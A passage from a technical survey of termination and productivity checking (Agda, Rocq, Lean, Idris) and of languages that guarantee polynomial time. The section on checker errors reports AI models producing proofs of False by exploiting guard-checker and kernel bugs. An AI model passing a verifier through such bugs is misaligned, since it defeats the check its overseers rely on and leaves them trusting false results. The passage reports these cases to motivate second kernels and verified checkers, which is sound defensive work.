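Next, the checker computes the matrix for every sequence of calls. To combine two matrices, it follows each route from an old input, through an input of the middle call, to a new input. A route that includes a "?" gives "?". Any other route gives "<" if either step is "<", and "=" if both are "=". If several routes connect the same two inputs, the checker keeps the strongest result.

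- P followed by P gives P, since the first input shrinks twice.
- Q followed by Q gives Q, since the first input never grows and the second shrinks twice.
- P followed by Q gives P, and so does Q followed by P. In both cases the first input shrinks once and the checker loses track of the second.

No new matrices appear, so P and Q cover call sequences of any length. Finally, the checker requires a "<" on the diagonal of each matrix that gives itself when combined with itself, meaning that some input is smaller than its earlier value. P has one for the first input and Q has one for the second, so the Ackermann function passes.

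The final step is sufficient because Ramsey's theorem implies that any infinite sequence of calls, after some initial stretch, divides into blocks that all have the same combined matrix, and that combining that matrix with itself leaves it unchanged. A "<" on its diagonal then means that one input shrinks in every block, forever. Lee and colleagues also give a direct argument for the Ackermann function. If the sequence eventually consists only of call 3, the second input shrinks forever. Otherwise call 1 or call 2 occurs infinitely often, so the first input shrinks infinitely often and never grows.

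The test can also follow values that change places. One of the paper's examples is:

```
p m n r = p m (r - 1) n,  if r > 0
        = p r (n - 1) m,  if r = 0 and n > 0
        = m,              otherwise
```

Unlike the Ackermann function, this function can't be shown to terminate by ranking its three inputs in a fixed order of priority. But each call passes on all three values and lowers one of them, so an infinite sequence of calls would lower at least one value infinitely often.

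### What the size-change test costs and misses

The set of matrices can become very large. A matrix for k inputs has k² entries, each with three possible values, so there are 3^(k²) possible matrices, or 81 for two inputs and more than 800 billion for five. Lee and colleagues proved that the test is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. They found this complexity surprisingly high for such a simple principle. Ordinary programs need not reach the worst case. The Ackermann function, for example, needs only two matrices.

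The test is decidable, but it rejects some functions that terminate. It assumes that any sequence of calls could happen, regardless of the conditions the program checks. A function that counts up from 1 and stops at 100 therefore fails, because its only input grows. The matrices may also be incomplete. Lee and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always find the most precise matrices, but leaving out a relation never makes the test unsound.

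Programs that pass the size-change test compute exactly the *multiply recursive* functions, as Neil Jones conjectured and Ben-Amram (2002) proved in *General Size-Change Termination and Lexicographic Descent*. These are the functions definable by recursion in which each recursive call shrinks one input and leaves unchanged those before it in a fixed order, as in the Ackermann function. The size-change test therefore accepts more programs than a check for such an order, but the extra programs compute no additional functions. This result covers programs whose inputs and results are plain data. Agda also allows functions that return functions, and with these even structural recursion can define functions that grow faster than any multiply recursive one, as it can in System T.

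Idris uses the size-change principle too, but its totality check is optional because Idris is meant for general-purpose programming. When a programmer marks a function `total`, Idris checks that it handles every case, terminates, and calls only total functions. If the function is meant to run forever, Idris instead checks that it keeps producing output.

### Euclid's algorithm and well-founded recursion

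Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is a short function that always terminates but does not fit these patterns:

```
gcd a 0 = a
gcd a b = gcd b (a mod b)
```

Given 48 and 18, Euclid's algorithm goes through the pairs (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and returns 6. The second input shrinks at every step because the remainder after dividing by b is less than b. But the function calculates `a mod b` rather than obtaining it by taking b apart, so Rocq rejects the definition (Pennings, 2025, *Well-founded recursion in Rocq*).

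Pennings adds in a footnote that Rocq accepts the function if b is replaced with b' + 1 in the second equation. Rocq can then simplify the remainder to b' minus something, and its library defines subtraction so that the guard checker recognizes the result as a part of b'. Both versions compute the same function, but Rocq accepts only the rewritten one because the guard condition is syntactic.

The general repair is *well-founded recursion*. A relation is well-founded if it has no infinite descending chain. "Less than" is well-founded on the whole numbers from zero upwards, but not on the integers, where −1, −2, −3 and so on descend forever. Rocq will accept Euclid's algorithm if the programmer names "less than" as the relation and proves two facts:

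- "Less than" is well-founded on whole numbers.
- If b is above 0, then a mod b is less than b.

Rocq's standard library already contains proofs of both.

This is still structural recursion, but on a proof. A number is *accessible* if every smaller number is accessible. In Rocq, a proof that b is accessible is data that contains a proof for each smaller number. The function takes this proof as an extra input and passes the part about a mod b to the recursive call. The proof works like fuel, except that the programmer doesn't have to calculate an amount. Rocq removes the proof when it translates the function into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so the program that runs has no timer to count down. One of Harper's objections to writing the same algorithm in System T therefore doesn't apply here.

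Pennings compares several tools that set this up. Rocq's developers recommend one of them, Equations, which makes it easy to prove that the result is the greatest common divisor but generates OCaml code that is hard to read. An older command, Program Fixpoint, makes the same proof much harder and relies on an extra axiom.

### Recursors and measures in Lean

Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof, provides a *recursor* for each data type. It does not accept recursive definitions, so it has no guard checker. The recursor for whole numbers carries out primitive recursion, with results of any type, including functions. When a programmer writes a structurally recursive function, Lean translates it into recursors before the kernel checks it.

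If that fails, Lean tries well-founded recursion. The programmer can state a *measure*, a quantity that must shrink with every recursive call, or let Lean look for one. According to Lean's reference manual, the candidates include the sizes of the inputs and differences between numbers that the program has compared. These differences are useful for loops that count upwards. In a binary search between positions i and j of a list, for example, j − i shrinks at every step although i may grow. Lean also tries combinations of measures in order of priority, which is how it handles the Ackermann function.

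Lean then has to prove that the measure shrinks in each recursive call. For a function that computes the nth Fibonacci number from the previous two, it must show that n − 1 < n and n − 2 < n when n is greater than 1. The condition matters because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so n − 1 is not less than n when n is 0.

Lean's automatic proofs can fail for functions that do terminate. An example in the manual replaces one call in the Ackermann function, so that A(x + 1, y + 1) calls A(⌊x/2⌋ + 1, y) instead of A(x + 1, y). The function still terminates because the first input never grows in this call and the second shrinks. But Lean's default method treats the first input as unchanged only if the expression is the same. Otherwise it tries to prove that ⌊x/2⌋ + 1 is less than x + 1, which is false when x is 0. The programmer then has to write a proof by hand.

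Well-founded recursion also makes a function harder for the kernel to evaluate, because the kernel has to unfold the termination proof too. Lean automatically proves the function's equations, so programmers can still use them to prove facts about it, but the function works poorly inside types, where the kernel may need to evaluate it.

Lean's approach is easier to trust than Rocq's. An error in Lean's search for a measure cannot by itself produce a proof of False, because the kernel then checks the translated function. Rocq's guard checker is part of the kernel, so its errors are more dangerous.

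### Sized types

Quicksort fails a structural check because it sorts new lists made by filtering the old one. *Sized types* address this by recording an upper limit on the data's size in its type. The filtering function's type can state that, given a list of size at most i, it returns a list of size at most i. Quicksort removes the first item before filtering, which lowers the limit, so the checker can confirm from the types alone that both recursive calls receive smaller lists.

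Agda's standard termination check uses call matrices. Sized types, which Tan and Forster describe as Agda's method, are an optional extension. The extension includes an infinite size for data with no stated limit, and its rules allow this size to count as smaller than itself. A function can then appear to shrink its input forever, and Agda users have proved False this way. Agda's safe mode therefore forbids sized types.

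### Ways around the check

Each system lets programmers use functions that fail the termination check, but at a price.

| System | Option | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | `NON_TERMINATING` | Agda does not evaluate the function while checking types, so proofs cannot rely on its results |
| Agda | `TERMINATING` | Protection against proofs of False |
| Rocq | Switching off guard checking | Protection against proofs of False |
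| Lean | `partial` | The ability to prove anything about what the function computes |
| Idris | `partial` | The right to call the function from one marked `total` |
| Idris | `assert_total` | The guarantee that functions marked `total` terminate |

Lean's `partial` is safe because the kernel treats the function as an unknown function of the stated type. Lean also requires evidence that the result type has at least one value, which rules out `boom`. `TERMINATING` makes Agda assume that the function ends, and Agda does not allow it in safe mode.

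If the shop accepts proofs from an AI, it has to make sure they don't use an option that removes the protection against proofs of False. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, including any functions that skipped the guard check.

### Errors in the checkers

A termination checker can itself have bugs that let it accept a function that never terminates. Debian's copy of the Coq developers' list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, includes a guard-checker error that was probably introduced in a mid-1990s version and that they fixed in 2008. The developers judged that users were unlikely to trigger it by chance. That is reassuring when people make honest mistakes, but much less so when an AI system searches for any proof the checker will accept.

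Stérin reported in 2026 that an AI model had found proofs of False in Rocq, many of them through the guard checker. Rocq's developers had already fixed several guard-checking errors in version 9.1, released in September 2025, and another in version 9.2 in March 2026, according to Rocq's changelog. VulnCheck, a security company, dates one of the flaws to Coq 8.20. It seems to have arrived with the 2024 relaxation, which made nested recursive functions easier to write. NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes another that version 9.2.0 fixed. With either flaw, `Print Assumptions` listed no assumptions for the resulting proof of False. A further flaw affects version 9.2.0, and in late August 2026 the developers had not adopted a proposed fix, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026).

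Lean had similar trouble that summer, although not with its termination check. On July 22 its developers fixed a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026). On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which the kernel accepted. The Lean developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* attributes this to an error in how the kernel handled some data type definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour later. They describe the problem as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

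A common precaution is to check important proofs with a second, independently written kernel. Lean's main second kernel, nanoda, did not have this error, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz disproof because of an unrelated error. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's error. The postmortem concludes that a second kernel still helps, since the false proof needed two separate errors to pass both kernels, but that users must keep both up to date.

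Lean's developers fixed more kernel errors in August, including one that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models (Lean, 2026). An OpenAI agent then wrote two proofs of False exploiting this error, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another of the errors, so two kernels can share a mistake, particularly if one follows the other's design. The developers now run the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests alternative kernels on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

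### Verified checkers

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. The MetaRocq project has written a type checker for Rocq in Rocq and verified it, but the verification assumes certain properties of the guard checker, which is a separate component. Tan and Forster have rewritten the whole guard checker in Rocq as a first step towards replacing that assumption with a proof. The next step is to state the guard condition precisely, and then to prove that the checker accepts only functions that satisfy it. The release notes for MetaRocq's *v1.4 9.0.1* record a repair to one of the project's own proofs, which had relied on a hole in the guard checker.

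Implementing the guard condition correctly helps only if the condition itself rules out functions that run forever. Rocq cannot prove that its full logic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of this kind. Tan and Forster instead propose to show that Rocq's logic is consistent if a simpler one is, so users would only have to trust the simpler logic. They also think Rocq might eventually prove the consistency of a version of itself with a limited number of universes.

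Agda has a similar project, Agda Core, a small version of the language written in Agda. In *Termination Checking in Agda Core*, Jacques (2026) built a checker for a guard condition. Whenever the checker accepts a function, it returns a certificate proving that the function meets the condition, so users do not have to trust the method that found the proof. Jacques also wrote precise rules for the size-change test but did not complete a working checker for them.

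## Programs that must run forever

A server should keep answering requests until someone switches it off. Turner himself raised this as an objection to total programming, in which every program halts, asking "If all programs terminate, how do we write an operating system?" One solution is the host loop that runs a LOOP rule once per request. Turner's own solution keeps more of the server inside the total language by treating an operating system as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses. The program no longer has to finish, but each response has to arrive after finitely many steps.

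### Data and codata

This approach needs two kinds of type. *Data*, such as numbers and ordinary lists, is always finite, whereas *codata* may be infinite. A simple codata type is the *stream*, an endless list made up of a first item (its head) and another stream (its tail). Turner's symbol `<>` joins the two, so the stream of zeros is

```
zeros = 0 <> zeros
```

The definition of `zeros` resembles the forbidden definition `loop n = 1 + loop n`, but evaluation pauses whenever it reaches a `<>`. A program that takes three items from the stream gets three zeros, and the rest stays unevaluated. An endless program is *productive* if it always delivers its next piece of output after finitely many steps, as `zeros` does.

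Under Turner's rule for finite data, each recursive call must receive a part of the caller's input. His rule for codata is the mirror image. *Corecursion* puts no condition on the input, but each call must add a piece to the output. A refund service fits this pattern:

```
serve (order <> rest) = refund order <> serve rest
```

If `refund` is total, the service computes each payment in finitely many steps. The compiler has to distinguish data, such as lists, from codata, such as streams. A recursive function over a stream, such as one that adds up every payment the service will ever make, might never finish. Corecursion that produced an ordinary list could make the list infinite, and induction on lists would then be invalid.

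Proofs about streams use *coinduction* instead. To prove two streams equal, one shows that their heads are equal and that their tails are equal, and the proof for the tails may assume the claim itself. Suppose the shop wants to know whether capping payments after the service computes them has the same effect as building the cap into the service:

```
cap (p <> ps)               = min p 500 <> cap ps
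serveCapped (order <> rest) = min (refund order) 500 <> serveCapped rest
```

The claim is that `cap (serve orders)` equals `serveCapped orders` for every stream of orders. Both streams begin with the smaller of `refund order` and 500, and their tails are `cap (serve rest)` and `serveCapped rest`, which are equal by the claim. The proof can use the claim without being circular because it does so only after matching one more payment. Unfolding the proof a thousand times shows that the first thousand payments agree, and the same works for any other number. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, defends coinductive proofs in much the same way.

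### The guardedness check

Rocq and Agda check productivity with a syntactic condition that goes back to Coquand's *Infinite objects in type theory* (1994). In Rocq's version, every recursive call must be inside at least one constructor, such as `<>`, and nothing else. The definition of `zeros` passes because its only recursive call comes directly after `<>`.

This function, which keeps only the items that pass a test, fails:

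```
filter test (x <> xs) = x <> filter test xs,  if test x
                      = filter test xs,       otherwise
```

Rocq correctly rejects the second recursive call, which has no `<>` around it. If the shop filters its payments for those above $400 and the service never again pays that much, `filter` will search forever.

The check also rejects some productive definitions. Atkey and McBride, in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*, compare two definitions like these:

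```
nats    = 0 <> map addOne nats
badnats = 0 <> mapPairs addOne badnats
```

Both `map` and `mapPairs` add one to every item of a stream, but `mapPairs` reads two items before it returns any. `nats`, which uses `map`, delivers 0, 1, 2 and so on. `badnats`, which uses `mapPairs`, delivers 0 and then hangs, because `mapPairs` needs the second item of `badnats` before it can return anything, and that is the item it has to deliver next. The guardedness check rejects both definitions, because each puts its recursive call inside a function that is not a constructor. A programmer can get `nats` past the check by writing it as `from 0`, where `from n = n <> from (n + 1)`.

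### The sieve of Eratosthenes

Other productive programs are much harder to repair. Turner popularized this one, which lists the prime numbers:

```
primes          = sieve (from 2)
sieve (p <> xs) = p <> sieve (filter (notDivisibleBy p) xs)
```

The sieve of Eratosthenes takes the first number as a prime, removes that number's multiples from the rest, and repeats. `filter` always finds another number here, but only because there are infinitely many primes. Turner acknowledged that a total version needs an explicit limit on the gap between consecutive primes.

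*Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* (Gibbons 2025) studies a version by Richard Bird that is closer to the ancient method. Bird's program defines the primes and the composite numbers in terms of each other. The primes are 2, followed by every number from 3 upwards that is not composite. The composites are the multiples of each prime p, starting from p², merged in order. The initial 2 supplies the composite 4, which is enough to show that 3 is prime. With 3, the program has the composites up to 9, which is enough to find 5 and 7. The first n primes supply the composites up to the square of the nth prime, so the program keeps going only if the next prime is below that square. It always is, because there is a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double. Without the initial 2, the program would produce nothing, since it would need a composite to find the first prime and a prime to find the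 first composite.

The program's productivity therefore depends on a theorem of number theory, which the programmer would have to prove or assume. Bird set the proof as a textbook exercise, but his published hint was wrong, and Gibbons worked out a correct proof after Francisco Lieberich pointed out the error. Gibbons likes Turner's idea of writing everything in a simple syntactic style, but fears that it is "still some way off".

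### Types that track when output is available

*Copatterns* define a stream by stating its head and its tail:

```
head (from n) = n
tail (from n) = from (n + 1)
```

*Undecidability of Equality for Codata Types* (Berger and Setzer, 2018) shows that guarded definitions translate into copatterns line by line, so copatterns alone do not make more programs acceptable. They solve a different problem, which arises when a program takes a stream apart by matching it against `x <> xs`. Such a match assumes that every stream equals its head joined to its tail. The paper proves that no decidable equality for streams has this property, yet Rocq and Agda need decidable equality to check types. As a result, when programmers define streams by their constructor in Rocq, evaluating an expression can change its type, as it also could in earlier versions of Agda. Rocq still allows such definitions, but its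 manual recommends a style similar to copatterns.

Combining copatterns with *sized types* lets the checker accept more programs. A size limits how large finite data can be, or how deeply a program may observe codata. *Normalization by Evaluation in the Delay Monad* (2014) uses copatterns and sized types this way in Agda. The type of `map` can specify that if the first i items of the input are available, so are the first i items of the output. Computing the first i + 1 items of `nats` then requires only its first i items, so the checker accepts the definition. `mapPairs` cannot have this type, so `badnats` still fails. The drawback is that Agda's sized types have a flaw, which is why its safe mode forbids them.

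Hiroshi Nakano introduced *guarded recursion*, which uses a type ▷A, read "later A". Atkey and McBride describe ▷A as the type of values of A that are only available "tomorrow". The constructor `<>` takes an item today and a stream tomorrow, and returns a stream today. A recursive definition may use its own value only tomorrow. `zeros` follows this rule, but `filter` breaks it because its second case would have to return tomorrow's stream today.

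This is useful when different people or AI systems write different parts of a program. Suppose the shop writes the service's main loop and an AI supplies only the function `step`:

```
serveWith step (order <> rest) = step order (serveWith step rest)
```

The right-hand side contains no `<>`, so a guardedness check rejects `serveWith` whatever `step` does. The service is productive if `step` pays the customer and then continues with the stream it received, but it never pays anyone if `step` just returns that stream. Guarded recursion distinguishes the two cases by giving `step` the type Order → ▷Stream → Stream, where ▷Stream is a stream available only one step later. A function of this type cannot return the stream it received unchanged, so it has to deliver a payment first. The checker can verify this from `step` alone.

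Nakano's types are too strict for some purposes. A function that copies the first ten items of a stream into an ordinary list does not type-check, because each tail becomes available only at the next time step and the list has to be complete at the current one. Atkey and McBride solve this by attaching each delay to a named *clock*. A stream that is well typed for every clock is complete, and programs can read any number of items from it. The output of `map` runs on the same clock as its input, whereas `mapPairs` requires a complete input, so the checker accepts `nats` and rejects `badnats`. *Garlene* (2026) brings guarded recursion to Lean.

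### Why no check is exact

In a general-purpose language, a program that first runs an arbitrary program M and then outputs zeros forever is productive exactly when M halts, so productivity is undecidable. *Complexity of Fractran and Productivity* (Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks, 2009) proves that it is harder than the halting problem. Deciding productivity is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, so no algorithm can confirm all productive programs or all unproductive ones.

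The result holds even for very simple definitions that only copy and rearrange items. One example is a stream of identical dots. The first item is a dot, and every later item m is a copy of item m/2 if m is even, or of item 3m + 1 if m is odd. To find item 3, the program follows the copies through items 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The stream is productive exactly when the Collatz conjecture is true.

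Productivity becomes decidable if definitions cannot look up items elsewhere in a stream in this way. *Data-Oblivious Stream Productivity* (2008) gives an algorithm for "pure" definitions, whose functions take streams apart only from the front. One unproductive example is

```
j = 0 <> 1 <> everyOther j
```

where `everyOther` keeps the first, third and fifth items, and so on. This stream delivers 0, 1, 0, 0 and then hangs, because its fifth item is a copy of itself. Someone who tested only the first four items would miss the problem.

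### Endless computations as data

A total language can also describe a computation that may never deliver a result. Capretta's *delay monad* is a codata type with two constructors. `Now a` is a finished computation with result a, and `Later d` is one step followed by the rest of the computation, d. The Collatz calculation becomes:

```
collatz n = Now n,                   if n = 1
          = Later (collatz (n / 2)), if n is even
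          = Later (collatz (3*n+1)), otherwise
```

Both recursive calls are directly inside `Later`, so the definition passes the guardedness check. Starting from 27, the program produces 111 `Later`s and then `Now 1`. Unlike the LOOP version, it doesn't need a limit on the number of steps. If some starting number never reaches 1, the program produces `Later`s forever, which is still productive.

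Capretta shows that every computable function has a version of this kind, including those undefined on some inputs. A total language can therefore express an interpreter for Python, or for itself, that produces one `Later` per step. The interpreter returns a description of the run instead of its result, so it does not contradict the earlier theorem about self-interpreters. No total function can determine whether an arbitrary description ever reaches a `Now`. An outside loop has to keep removing `Later`s to get the result.

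McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, separates the definition of a recursive function from the method of running it. The definition becomes a tree of requests for the results of recursive calls, each with a function that continues once the result arrives. The same tree can run with a fixed supply of fuel or as a delayed computation. It can also yield the exact statement needed to prove that the function is total. McBride concludes that total and partial languages can do the same things, and that "the difference is in what you can promise". Even a delayed computation comes with the small promise that it will "obey control-C", since the host can stop it at each `Later` step.

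*Interaction trees* add communication with the outside world. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, build them from three constructors in Rocq. `Ret` ends with a result, and `Tau` takes a silent step, like `Later`. `Vis` names an event, such as a payment, and contains a function from the outside world's response to the rest of the tree. As an interaction tree, the refund service is

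```
service = Vis NextOrder (order ->
            Vis (Pay (refund order)) (receipt ->
              service))
```

Evaluating an interaction tree in Rocq doesn't carry out its events, such as making a payment. Rocq translates the tree into OCaml, where a short handwritten loop carries out each event and passes the response back to the tree. Only this loop has to run forever. Xia and colleagues use interaction trees to specify web servers, and their tools can test real servers such as Apache against a specification over a network.

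### What the refund service guarantees

If the checker accepts `serve`, each payment takes finitely many steps to compute, however long the service runs. But productivity alone does not ensure that customers get paid. A service that reads two orders before paying either is productive on a complete stream of orders, but it gets stuck if the second customer won't order until the first is paid. Clocks can prevent this, because when the payments run on the same clock as the orders, the nth payment can depend only on the first n orders. A simpler solution is to define a service as a function that takes one order and returns a payment and the service for the next order.

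Interaction trees guarantee less. Rocq accepts `spin = Tau spin` because every `Tau` counts as output, but a customer would wait forever for a response. The shop would need a separate proof that every order leads to a payment. *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (Yang, Yin and Chen, 2026) provides a language for stating such requirements, using temporal logic operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Fair Reactive Programming* (Cave, Ferreira and colleagues) expresses similar requirements as types.

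The $500 limit is harder to check for a program that runs forever. A checker can answer any question about how a LOOP rule handles a single order by running the rule. An endless service makes infinitely many payments in a single run, so whether it ever overpays is undecidable, even if every order is identical. The service could count the orders and pass the count as n to the earlier rule, which pays 501 only if M halts within n steps.

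Productivity also doesn't limit how long a customer waits. If `refund` contained the earlier 12-line LOOP program, a single order with X = 5 would hold up every later customer for longer than anyone could wait, and the service would still be productive.

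## Languages that guarantee polynomial time

A refund rule that always halts can still run far longer than the shop can wait. A stricter kind of language contains only programs that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that each program has fixed numbers c and k such that it takes at most c·nᵏ + c steps on an input of n symbols. Doubling the length of the input multiplies this limit by at most 2ᵏ. By contrast, a program that takes 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long with each extra symbol.

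In the 1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed polynomial time as the dividing line between feasible and infeasible computation. Researchers in *implicit computational complexity* look for languages whose rules ensure that every program runs in polynomial time, without the programmer stating a limit. Datalog has a similar guarantee for database queries, but these researchers want one for computation in general.

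### Cobham's size limits

In 1964 Cobham described the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines or steps. In a modern version, the inputs are strings of binary digits. Write ε for the empty string, yi for the string y followed by the digit i, and |y| for the length of y. Cobham's *recursion on notation* removes one digit per call:

f(ε, x) = g(x)
f(yi, x) = hᵢ(y, x, f(y, x))

A LOOP program given a 100-digit binary number can repeat a block about 2¹⁰⁰ times, whereas recursion on notation makes only 100 calls. That is not enough by itself, because the results can grow. Let plus(a, b) add one digit to b for each digit of a, and define

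pow(ε) = 1
pow(yi) = plus(pow(y), pow(y))

Each call doubles the length of the result. A 3-digit input gives an 8-digit result, and a 50-digit input gives a result with more than 10¹⁵ digits.

Cobham therefore required the programmer to name a function j, already in the class, whose result is always at least as long as f's. To allow long enough limits, he included a "smash" function of x and y whose result has |x|·|y| + 1 digits. Composing smash with itself can produce results of any polynomial length but not of exponential length, so no j is large enough for pow.

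The drawback is that someone has to prove the size condition for every recursion. Heraud and Nowak (2011) point out in *A Formalization of Polytime Functions* that this prevents a program from checking whether a definition belongs to Cobham's class.

### Safe recursion

Bellantoni and Cook (1992), in *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions*, replaced the size condition with a rule about where values may go. They write a function's *normal* inputs before a semicolon and its *safe* inputs after it. A function may recurse on a normal input but not on a safe one. The recursion scheme becomes

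f(ε, x; a) = g(x; a)
f(yi, x; a) = hᵢ(y, x; a, f(y, x; a))

The recursive result f(y, x; a) enters hᵢ as a safe input. The rule for combining functions keeps it safe:

f(x; a) = h(r(x; ); t(x; a))

Here h's normal input, r(x; ), can depend only on normal inputs, so the result of one recursion can't control how many times another repeats. The basic operations on safe inputs only add a digit, remove a digit, or choose between values according to the last digit.

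Heraud and Nowak write out addition and multiplication in this style, using the length of a string to represent a number:

plus(ε; b) = b
plus(ai; b) = plus(a; b)1

times(ε, b; ) = ε
times(ai, b; ) = plus(b; times(a, b; ))

A checker can approve both by looking at the positions:

1. `plus` recurses on a, so a must be normal. It does nothing with the recursive result except append a digit, so b can be safe.
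2. `times` recurses on a and passes b to the normal position of `plus`, so both its inputs must be normal.
3. The recursive result times(a, b; ) goes into the safe position of `plus`, as the scheme requires.

For example, times(11, 111; ) = plus(111; plus(111; ε)) = 111111, so 2 × 3 = 6. The definition of pow fails the same inspection:

pow(yi; ) = plus(pow(y; ); pow(y; ))

The recursive result is used for both inputs of `plus`, one of which is normal. `plus` cannot be rewritten to take two safe inputs. Bellantoni and Cook prove that a function's result is never longer than its longest safe input plus some polynomial in the lengths of its normal inputs, and adding two safe strings of equal length would double that length. The same limit keeps the length of a recursive function's result polynomial, because each of the |y| calls adds a polynomial number of digits to the previous result instead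 of multiplying its length.

Bellantoni and Cook proved that the definable functions that take only normal inputs are exactly the polynomial-time functions. Heraud and Nowak checked a version of this proof in Coq and derived an explicit polynomial bound on each function's running time.

### Insertion sort and Hofmann's diamonds

Safe recursion also rejects harmless programs. Insertion sort is a standard example:

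```
sort Nil           = Nil
sort (Cons x rest) = insert x (sort rest)
```

`insert` has to recurse through the list that `sort rest` returned to find the right place for x. Safe recursion forbids this because that list is itself a recursive result, even though sorting doesn't change a list's length.

Martin Hofmann used this observation to design a language, later named LFPL. Hofmann (1999), in *Linear Types and Non Size-Increasing Polynomial Time Computation*, lets programmers nest recursions freely but does not let data grow. A value of type ◇, a "diamond", stands for one unit of size. Adding an item to a list uses up a diamond, and taking an item off gives it back. A program cannot create diamonds, and it may use each variable at most once. Aehlig and Schwichtenberg (2002), in *A syntactical analysis of non-size-increasing polynomial time computation*, write insertion sort in this system.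 With the diamonds d and e visible, it looks roughly like this:

```
sort Nil             = Nil
sort (Cons d x rest) = insert d x (sort rest)

insert d x Nil             = Cons d x Nil
insert d x (Cons e y rest) = Cons e (min x y) (insert d (max x y) rest)
```

The last equation receives two diamonds. It uses e for the smaller item and passes d along with the larger one. The items contain no diamonds, so the program may use x and y twice. A function that puts two copies of each item into a list fails, because it needs two diamonds for each item it removes and gets only one.

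If programs could copy functions, they could take exponential time even with short lists. In an example from *LFPL* (Hoffmann, 2026), each step of a recursion replaces a function f with one that applies f twice. After n steps, the resulting function makes 2ⁿ calls, although no list has grown. The single-use rule prevents this because it applies to functions as well as to diamonds.

The rule also excludes some fast programs. A shop program that turns each item on an order into two receipt lines runs quickly, but LFPL rejects it. The programmer would have to return a list of pairs of lines instead. Hoffmann proves that LFPL can compute every polynomial-time function whose output is no longer than its input, and that it can compute the other polynomial-time functions if the output may be a special stack instead of a list. The proof is machine-checked, and work on it uncovered errors in Martin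 Hofmann's 2002 proof, whose construction failed on very short inputs.

### Limits on copying

Other systems prevent rapid growth by controlling copying in general. They derive from *linear logic*, in which a program uses each value exactly once unless the value's type is marked with "!". Ordinary linear logic lets a program turn one value of type !A into two values of the same type, and then copy each of those.

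Yves Lafont's *soft linear logic* replaces this with a rule called multiplexing, which turns a value of type !A into a fixed number of values of type A. These copies lack the ! mark, so the program cannot copy them again. Baillot and Mogbil's *Soft lambda-calculus* builds a programming language on this rule and proves that a program finishes within s^(3(d+1)) steps, where s is the total number of symbols in the program and its input, and d is how deeply the ! marks are nested. The exponent can therefore be read from the program's text, but it can be large. At depth 2, the limit for 100 symbols is 10¹⁸ steps.

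Jean-Yves Girard's earlier *light linear logic* lets copies keep their mark, but a program cannot remove the mark to use the contents at the same level of nesting. The polynomial-time guarantee depends on this restriction. *On the complexity of stratified logics* (2010) extends a version of the logic with a rule for removing the mark, and the result can express functions that grow faster than exponentially.

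Insertion sort can be written in soft lambda-calculus, but not with the original types, so Baillot and Mogbil added recursive types and designed a new kind of list. Each system accepts a different set of algorithms, and Schimanski describes the systems as islands with few known links between them. Schimanski provides one link by translating LFPL into a version of light linear logic.

Such languages are useful to cryptographers, who usually prove a system secure only against attackers limited to polynomial time. *(Implicitly) Characterizing Probabilistic Polynomial Time as Used in Cryptography* (2026) presents a language for probabilistic polynomial-time programs. Its types attach a polynomial to the ! mark to limit how many copies of a value a program may need. The time needed to compute the value is multiplied by that polynomial.

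### Every function but not every program

A language can compute every polynomial-time *function* and still reject many polynomial-time *programs*. For example, safe recursion can sort a list but rejects insertion sort.

Proofs that a language can compute every polynomial-time function usually show how to simulate a Turing machine in it. If the machine finishes within p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial and n is the input length, the program repeats a simulated step p(n) times. The language therefore needs little more than loops that can run for any polynomial number of steps. Such a proof does not show that programmers can write the algorithms they would naturally choose. An AI could easily write a shop's refund rule as a simulated Turing machine, but nobody at the shop could read it.

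A diagonal argument shows that every total language leaves out some total function. The function it constructs takes longer than polynomial time, so the argument does not rule out a language for all polynomial-time functions.

Researchers are now trying to enlarge the set of accepted programs, which Bonfante (2010) treats as one of the field's main issues in *Observation of implicit complexity by non confluence*. *Declassification Policy for Program Complexity Analysis* (2024) accepts some loops that earlier systems of its type rejected because the data controlling them may grow. But it also accepts programs that never end, so it needs a separate termination check.

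No checker can accept exactly the polynomial-time programs of a general-purpose language. To see why, take any program M with its input built in, and consider:

```
def rule(order):
    n = length(order)
    if M halts within n steps:
        repeat 2**n times: do nothing
    return 0
```

If M never halts, this rule runs in polynomial time. If M halts after 8,000 steps, the rule takes exponential time on every order of length 8,000 or more. A checker that could always tell whether a program runs in polynomial time would therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can even confirm all polynomial-time programs and no others, because it could then be used to confirm every M that never halts, which is impossible. Limiting the checker to programs that always finish doesn't help, because this rule always finishes.

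If M never halts, the rule returns 0 for every order, so the function is still easy to express. A restricted language can contain the one-line program `return 0` and leave out this longer version.

*Linear Dependent Types and Relative Completeness* (2011) describes a type system that can prove the running time of every program in a small functional language. This is consistent with the argument above because the system's proofs may use any true statement of arithmetic, and no algorithm can recognize all of those.

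### Inferring a bound for ordinary code

*Automatic amortized resource analysis* (AARA) takes ordinary functional code and tries to find an upper limit on the resources it uses. Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost developed it from the idea behind diamonds. The analysis gives each list an imaginary supply of credits, called its *potential*, and removes one credit for each operation it counts. If the credits never run out, the starting number is an upper limit on the number of counted operations.

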